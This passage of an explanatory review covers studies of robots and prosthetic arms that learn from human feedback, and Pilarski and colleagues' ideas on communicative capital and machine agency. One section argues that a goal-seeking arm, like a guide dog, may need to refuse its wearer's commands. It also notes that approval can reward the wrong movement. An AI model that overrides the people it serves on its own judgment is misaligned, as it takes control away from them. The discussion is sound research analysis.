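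This gain did not require a person. Jagodnik and colleagues also wrote a simple rule that scored each reach on the same scale, according to whether the hand stayed at the target and how far it overshot. Arms trained with the rule succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from adding a score at the end of each movement, whether a person or a rule supplies it. Arms trained by more consistent raters did not learn detectably better, although ten people are too few to settle that.

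Their set-up differed from the Nao study in several ways that favour feedback. The movement was harder to learn, the raters could give it their full attention, and training lasted hours instead of minutes. Each rating also applied to a whole reach that had already finished, so a slow response was still matched to the right movement. The two studies cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

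Giving the two jobs to different people does not guarantee success. In *Human-Actor Human-Critic*, Beck (2020) had one person drive a simulated car for 60 minutes, weaving on purpose, while another watched the replay and gave steering corrections. The corrections carried more information than a key press because they had a direction and a size, but the results were inconclusive. Beck had no record of the ideal steering to score the trained driver against, and thought the corrections might be too noisy to learn from. The Nao task avoids the first problem because the programmed elbow supplies the right answer at every moment.

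### When one person does both

Taking turns between controlling a machine and training it is a middle course. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *ASHA*, had 12 people steer a simulated seven-joint arm with their eyes, using an ordinary webcam. The participants gave feedback only after each attempt, by pressing a button to indicate whether it had succeeded. Over 50 attempts, or about 11 minutes, most people succeeded more often than with an interface that did not adapt. The improvement was statistically significant in both tasks tested this way, flipping light switches and reaching for bottles. People also reported feeling more in control.

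That is one judgement every 13 seconds, compared with more than one a second from the most active of Mathewson and Pilarski's participants. This was enough because the arm had practised useful movements beforehand without the user, and only had to learn what each pattern of gaze meant. When someone failed and then succeeded, the system assumed that the failed attempts had the same goal and learned from them too. In tests with simulated users, the full method succeeded in 83 per cent of attempts at the switches and 79 per cent at the bottles, while a standard learner starting from scratch never succeeded.

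Researchers working on powered hip supports for walking have also reduced what they ask of the wearer. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, asked eight healthy people to compare pairs of assistance patterns to learn what each person preferred. These preferences held up when the researchers later tested each preferred pattern against an altered version. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Speed-adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy Via Sim-to-real Reinforcement Learning*, used simulation to learn the timing of the assistance, so wearers' comparisons only had to determine its strength.

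Another approach merges the two jobs, so that correcting the robot also teaches it. *BlenDAgger* (2026) analysed data from 14 non-experts who corrected a robot arm with a hand-held controller, using two methods of intervention. But the researchers retrained the robot on an expert's corrections, partly because retraining during a session would have taken too long. The study therefore covers what correcting a robot is like for beginners, but not how well their corrections teach it.

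Brain signals can replace the key press, as they did for the simulated robot arm in the previous section. That arm learned from error-related potentials, which are characteristic brain responses, detectable by electrodes on the scalp, that occur when someone sees a machine make a mistake. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), which uses the same method, the person only watches the arm. An earlier system, *An adaptive brain actuated system for augmenting rehabilitation*, used one person's movement-related brain activity to open and close a hand and the same person's error responses to train the learner. It predates the user study that Mathewson and Pilarski called the first of simultaneous control and feedback, so their claim holds best for deliberate feedback given to a robot.

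Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning*, tested whether both brain signals are usable at a faster pace. They analysed recordings from 21 people playing a version of the game Snake by imagining moving their left or right hand to turn the snake. The players believed they were steering, but the snake followed a set path and made a wrong turn 5 per cent of the time.

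The wrong turns produced a clear error response within about a third of a second, even while the players were imagining movements. Control worked less well, because most players' recordings of left-hand and right-hand imagery were too similar to tell apart reliably, perhaps because the game allowed only two seconds per move. After the games, Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues trained a learner on recordings from eight players whose signals showed at least some difference. They computed the reward from the known correct turns, not from the players' actual brain responses, and assumed that software would detect every error response.

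## Designing machines that learn from people and share control with them

Feedback helps the machine learn, but giving it takes attention that the person also needs to control the machine. Much of the advice Mathewson and Pilarski drew from their experiments is therefore about how to train the machine with less feedback.

### Asking people for less

In the user study, Mathewson and Pilarski wrote that people should not have to send control signals or feedback that the system cannot use. Their learner received most of its feedback while the elbow was at rest. It could instead have requested feedback only where it was uncertain, using the actor's spread as a rough guide, since a wide spread means that the actor has not converged on a movement for that situation. Mathewson and Pilarski did not try this, and the requests would also have interrupted the user.

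They also proposed a feedback budget, which would cap the number of presses or attach a penalty to each one. They expected this to reduce fatigue and bring out differences in how people teach. A budget of 100 presses in a five-minute run would allow about one every three seconds, less than a quarter of the rate of their most active participants. But a budget would work badly with adding presses to the reward, as they did, because once it ran out, the learner would treat the missing presses as a bad result. COACH would suit a budget better because it ignores steps without a press.

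Mathewson and Pilarski also recommended modelling each person's teaching style. Some trainers mostly praise and others mostly criticise, and some give feedback to guide the next movement while others react to the last one. If a person who usually criticises stops giving feedback, the arm is probably doing well, whereas silence from someone who usually praises suggests it is doing badly. They added that the model must allow for people changing as they gain practice or get tired.

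In their simulation paper, Mathewson and Pilarski suggested that predicting feedback could also reduce the person's workload, presumably because the learner could rely on its predictions when the person wasn't giving feedback. But a faulty model would repeat the trainer's mistakes at every step instead of once a second. Knox and Stone got their worst results when they added predicted feedback to the reward.

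The three experiments support this advice only by showing the problems that prompted it. In 2016 Mathewson and Pilarski proposed judging future systems by mental burden and the number of human interactions as well as by accuracy. They counted presses in the user study but did not measure mental burden.

### Communicative capital

Pilarski, Mathewson and their colleagues also saw teaching a machine as an investment. They use the term communicative capital for the shared signals, habits and predictions that a person and a machine build up by working together. Two people who stop a conversation to define a term lose a minute, but save time whenever they use the term afterwards. Similarly, a wearer might spend a session teaching a prosthetic arm what each muscle pattern means in order to save time later.

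According to Pilarski and colleagues, capital can form only if at least one partner is able to adapt, and the most capital will form when both partners have a high degree of agency. They define agency as the degree to which a system can have, seek and achieve goals, and list five attributes that a person or a machine may have.

| Attribute | Example |
|---|---|
| Is a mechanism | A controller turns muscle signals into motor commands by a fixed rule |
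| Adapts over time | Software learns which muscle pattern stands for which movement |
| Has a goal | A reinforcement learner acts to collect more reward |
| Models its partner as adapting | A wearer makes clear, distinct contractions because the software is learning from them |
| Models its partner as having a goal | A robot infers what a person is trying to do while the two assemble a toy |

The learner on the Nao robot had the first three. Its critic predicted a reward that included the person's presses, but it did not model the person as someone who learns, gets tired or has goals.

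Mathewson and colleagues describe experiments by Ann Edwards and colleagues that give the clearest example of communicative capital. Users controlled a robot arm one joint at a time, and the arm learned to predict which joint they would want next. When it suggested that joint, people finished tasks faster and with fewer switches. In another version the arm switched joints by itself. While it was learning to predict users, they also learned to predict its switches, and began moving the next joint before they heard the sound that announced the switch. People with long experience of adaptive arms benefited more than novices. But the arm learned by observing how people used it, so these results provide little evidence about training by approval.

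### From approval to shorthand

Pilarski and colleagues imagined in 2017 how a prosthetic arm and its wearer might build this capital in four stages. At the start, approval and disapproval are the only signals with an agreed meaning. The arm then learns which of the person's other signals, such as facial expression or tone of voice, predict approval. Next, the person uses those learned predictions to teach the arm simple commands, gestures such as pointing, and ways of switching between functions. Finally, the two develop shorthand, so a brief cue can stand for a longer instruction.

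The second stage follows from the way a critic learns. Suppose a camera adds the wearer's expression to the state, and a smile reliably comes one step before a "good" press worth 1. If there is no other reward, the critic's prediction for the smile rises to 1. With the Nao learner's discount factor of 0.9, a movement that brings on a smile from a state with a prediction of 0 then produces an error of

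δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9

before the person has pressed anything. The smile now does nearly all the work of the press, which makes training less tedious. The wearer would still have to press occasionally, because the prediction fades if smiles stop leading to reward.

In 2022 Mathewson and colleagues presented a revised version of the four stages and called it hypothetical. They added that during the third stage the person starts to understand how their behaviour affects the machine's learning. The evidence for the first stage is mixed, since key presses alone were enough in the 2011 simulation but gave the worst results in 2016. For the second stage, Mathewson and colleagues cite work by Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton on training user interfaces with facial expressions. They describe no experiment in which one person and one machine go through all four stages.

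### Whose goals the arm pursues

Pilarski and colleagues suggested that a goal-seeking arm's first goal could be the wearer's approval. The arm might also start with its own goals, which the wearer could override, such as keeping its motors from overheating or its battery from running flat. As the wearer's aims became clear, the arm would align its behaviour with them to win approval. Pilarski and colleagues thought it natural that this could happen during ordinary use.

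But approval is only evidence of what the wearer wants. An elbow that leaves its target and returns can receive more approving presses than one that stays there. A wearer who has missed something the arm has detected may also disapprove of a movement that is in their interest.

Pilarski and colleagues use guide dogs as a model of a good partnership. A guide dog must refuse a command when it perceives danger, and a dog that is too obedient counts as a failure. Control has to pass between dog and owner from moment to moment. Both need training, because the owner has to learn which commands the dog knows and how to expect it to respond. Pilarski and colleagues regard the instructor, who understands both partners, as crucial.

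An arm that learned only from approval would find it hard to learn this kind of disobedience. If its sensors detected that a pan handle was hot and it refused to close its hand, the wearer, unable to feel the heat, would think the arm wasn't working and press "bad". Enough presses would train the arm not to refuse. A built-in penalty for touching hot objects would prevent this only if it outweighed the presses. Mathewson and Pilarski deliberately gave feedback about the same range as the environmental penalty, so a single press could overrule the penalty in the user study. An arm that must sometimes refuse would need a much larger penalty, or a safety limit outside the learner that feedback cannot change. Pilarski and colleagues do not say how an arm that learns from approval would learn when to disobey, and the 2022 article lists aligning goals among the problems for future work.

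### Objections and replies

Pilarski and colleagues illustrate their theory with a graph of agency against capacity, which is how well the partnership performs on a measure such as the time a task takes. Maximum capacity is the best the pair could achieve, realised capacity is what they achieve now, and communicative capital lets them close the gap. The researchers gave neither agency nor capacity fixed units so that the scheme would fit different definitions of agency, but this also makes the theory very hard to refute. If a more autonomous arm performs worse, a defender can draw a different curve or say that the pair have not yet built enough capital.

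Pilarski and colleagues acknowledged much of this in the 2017 paper. They asked whether agency is continuous or discrete, and whether communicative capital is something researchers can identify or mainly a way of thinking. They proposed experiments that vary each partner's agency separately and are scored with established clinical tests, such as the Box-and-Blocks task, in which people move as many small blocks as they can in a minute.

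Adam Parker and colleagues had already run an experiment along these lines. Participants steered a robot arm, worn as an extra limb, around a confined space without touching the walls. They wore blindfolds and noise-cancelling headphones, so they had to rely on the arm's signals. The arm gave no signal in some trials, a signal on contact in others, and in the rest a signal that grew stronger as its learned prediction of a collision rose. With the predictive signals, the motors drew significantly less current, which indicates less pushing against the walls. This is good evidence that a machine's predictions can help a person who has almost no other information, but weaker evidence that they would help a wearer who can see the arm.

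Pilarski and colleagues also claimed in 2017 that a goal-seeking device, paired with a wearer who treats it as goal-seeking, "strictly increases the maximum capacity of a partnership". It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a learner flexible enough to copy any fixed controller can perform at least as well as that controller. It may not be able to perform better. For example, if a fixed controller already bends a single elbow perfectly, giving the arm goals cannot improve the movement.

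Mathewson and colleagues dropped the word "strictly" in 2022, and noted that partners who interfere with each other can achieve less than the sum of what each achieves alone. The two positions are compatible, since interference may do no more than keep a pair below their maximum. A pair that falls short of the sum can also still do better than the person alone. If a wearer could move 20 blocks a minute unaided and a robot could move 5, a pair that moved 22 would outperform both. But realised capacity is what matters to the wearer, and interference can easily reduce it. For example, when an elbow stops short of a cup, the wearer may tense harder just as the arm learns to bend further, and the hand overshoots. The 2017 paper says that experiments should look for this kind of oscillation.

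Wearers may also reject movements they did not command. Pilarski and colleagues answer this concern with Michael Gazzaniga's research on people whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In one experiment, the left half of a patient's brain saw a chicken claw and the right half saw snow. The patient chose a picture of a shovel with the left hand, which the right half controls. The left half, which controls speech, had not seen the snow, and when the experimenter asked about the choice, the patient said that a shovel is for cleaning out the chicken shed. Pilarski and colleagues suggest that the same tendency to explain our own actions might lead wearers to experience an arm's movements as their own.

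This analogy is hopeful at best. The patient was explaining a harmless choice by a hand that had always been part of their body. A wearer whose arm tips a cup of coffee may be able to explain the movement and still not want the arm to repeat it. Pilarski and colleagues concede that the effect would probably require the arm to return some kind of sensation. Edwards's experiments are more relevant, because users said they trusted the arm more as they got used to it. But that arm's only automatic action was to change which joint the user was controlling, and the user still made the movements.

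The 2022 article also raises the objection that a wearer may find it tiring to keep track of what the arm is learning, since people tend to expect a machine to behave the same way every time. Mathewson and colleagues write that earlier research has shown that more machine agency increases mental demands, but the work they cite is the 2016 trial, which had one volunteer and did not compare machines with different degrees of agency. They also warn that people may lose interest in an arm that adapts too slowly.

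### The partnership view since 2022

The Alberta group has kept developing the idea of the arm as a partner. *Joint Action is a Framework for Understanding Partnerships* (2024) applies research on how two people coordinate their movements to three kinds of prosthesis controller. In the first, the wearer switches between joints by hand; the second recognises muscle patterns; and the third predicts the next joint. The paper recommends that controllers learn more predictions and do more "coordination smoothing", which in research on human teamwork means adjusting your behaviour so that your partner can coordinate with it more easily. The paper is a conceptual analysis and does not report a new trial.

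Parker has suggested that future arms could communicate through touch, such as by stiffening slightly when they sense danger, according to Nelson Voice's *AI's predictive learning algorithm delivers real-time feedback to the prosthetic wearer*. This would be gentler than the guide dog's refusal because the wearer would feel a warning but could still go ahead. In the same article, Pilarski credits Parker with changing how he thinks about making machines better partners.

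The group's engineering work has also led to a company, Prismecha Robotics, which aims to make robotic prostheses work better. *Robotics researchers build on Edmonton's AI legacy* (Gallant, 2026) reports that it incorporated in April 2026. Its founder, Michael (Rory) Dawson, co-authored the 2011 study and is the lead research engineer at the laboratory Pilarski co-leads. Dawson told Gallant that people increasingly want to use robots with machine learning, but that the robots are not necessarily designed for it. Pilarski said that advances in AI are making it easier to design the basic elements of a robotic system. Both were speaking about robotics in general, and neither suggested that the company plans to have wearers train their arms through approval.

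### A ten-step guide

Mathewson and Pilarski's 2022 guide is for anyone building a system that learns from people, whether or not it involves a robot. It builds on Mathewson's *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), which has the same ten steps. Mathewson and Pilarski added more about the people affected, including fair pay for those who supply data, assessments of the system's effects on privacy and human rights, and ways to complain or withdraw after release.

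The first four steps concern design. The team states a testable hypothesis, consults the people with a stake in the system, sets a measurable goal and plans the data. It also sketches a solution using only a whiteboard and holds a premortem, in which it imagines that the project has failed and works out why. The next four steps are a cycle of building a simple model, evaluating it, weighing trade-offs such as cost against speed, and trying again. The last two cover release. The team tests the system with people who have not seen it before, prepares for attacks and misuse, and reports the results and their limits.

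Mathewson and Pilarski do not compare projects that followed the guide's advice with projects that did not. They say that attending to human factors takes extra time and energy, and that no exercise can foresee every harm. Still, three of the guide's recommendations would have been useful in the armband experiments.

Designers can ask the people affected by a system how they would judge it. Someone wearing a prosthetic arm might care less about average angular error, Mathewson and Pilarski's main measure, than about delays, how often they drop a cup, how much they have to watch the arm and how tired they are by evening. A prosthetist might count visits for retuning. The guide recommends tracking measures like these alongside the one the learner optimises.

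Another suggestion in the 2022 guide is to compare the learner with a person doing its job by hand. In the armband task, this person would see only the elbow's angle and the filtered muscle signal, and would move the elbow with a slider. If they tracked the target badly, the problem would probably be the muscle signal, and better learning would not help much. An even simpler baseline would be a fixed rule that bends the elbow to one preset angle when the signal is high and straightens it to another when it is low. Because the target rested in only two positions, this rule might have done well without any learning. The 2019 version notes that the people concerned might be satisfied with the baseline, but the 2022 guide omits this remark. The guide also suggests having someone try to make the system fail, for example by pressing "good" at the worst moments. In the user study, Mathewson and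 Pilarski thought that a deliberately hostile trainer might stop their learner from settling on a policy.

A premortem could start from the assumption that a wearer has taken the arm home and given up on it after a month. The wearer's key presses may have come too late and rewarded the wrong movements. The wearer may have stopped pressing once the arm worked, after which its behaviour got worse. Sweat or a shifting socket may have changed the muscle signal. Or the wearer may never have had a hand free for the keys, since someone using a prosthesis to zip up a backpack needs the other hand to hold the bag. The team could deal with some of these problems before building anything, by correcting for delay, treating the absence of a press as neutral and finding a way to give feedback that leaves both hands free.
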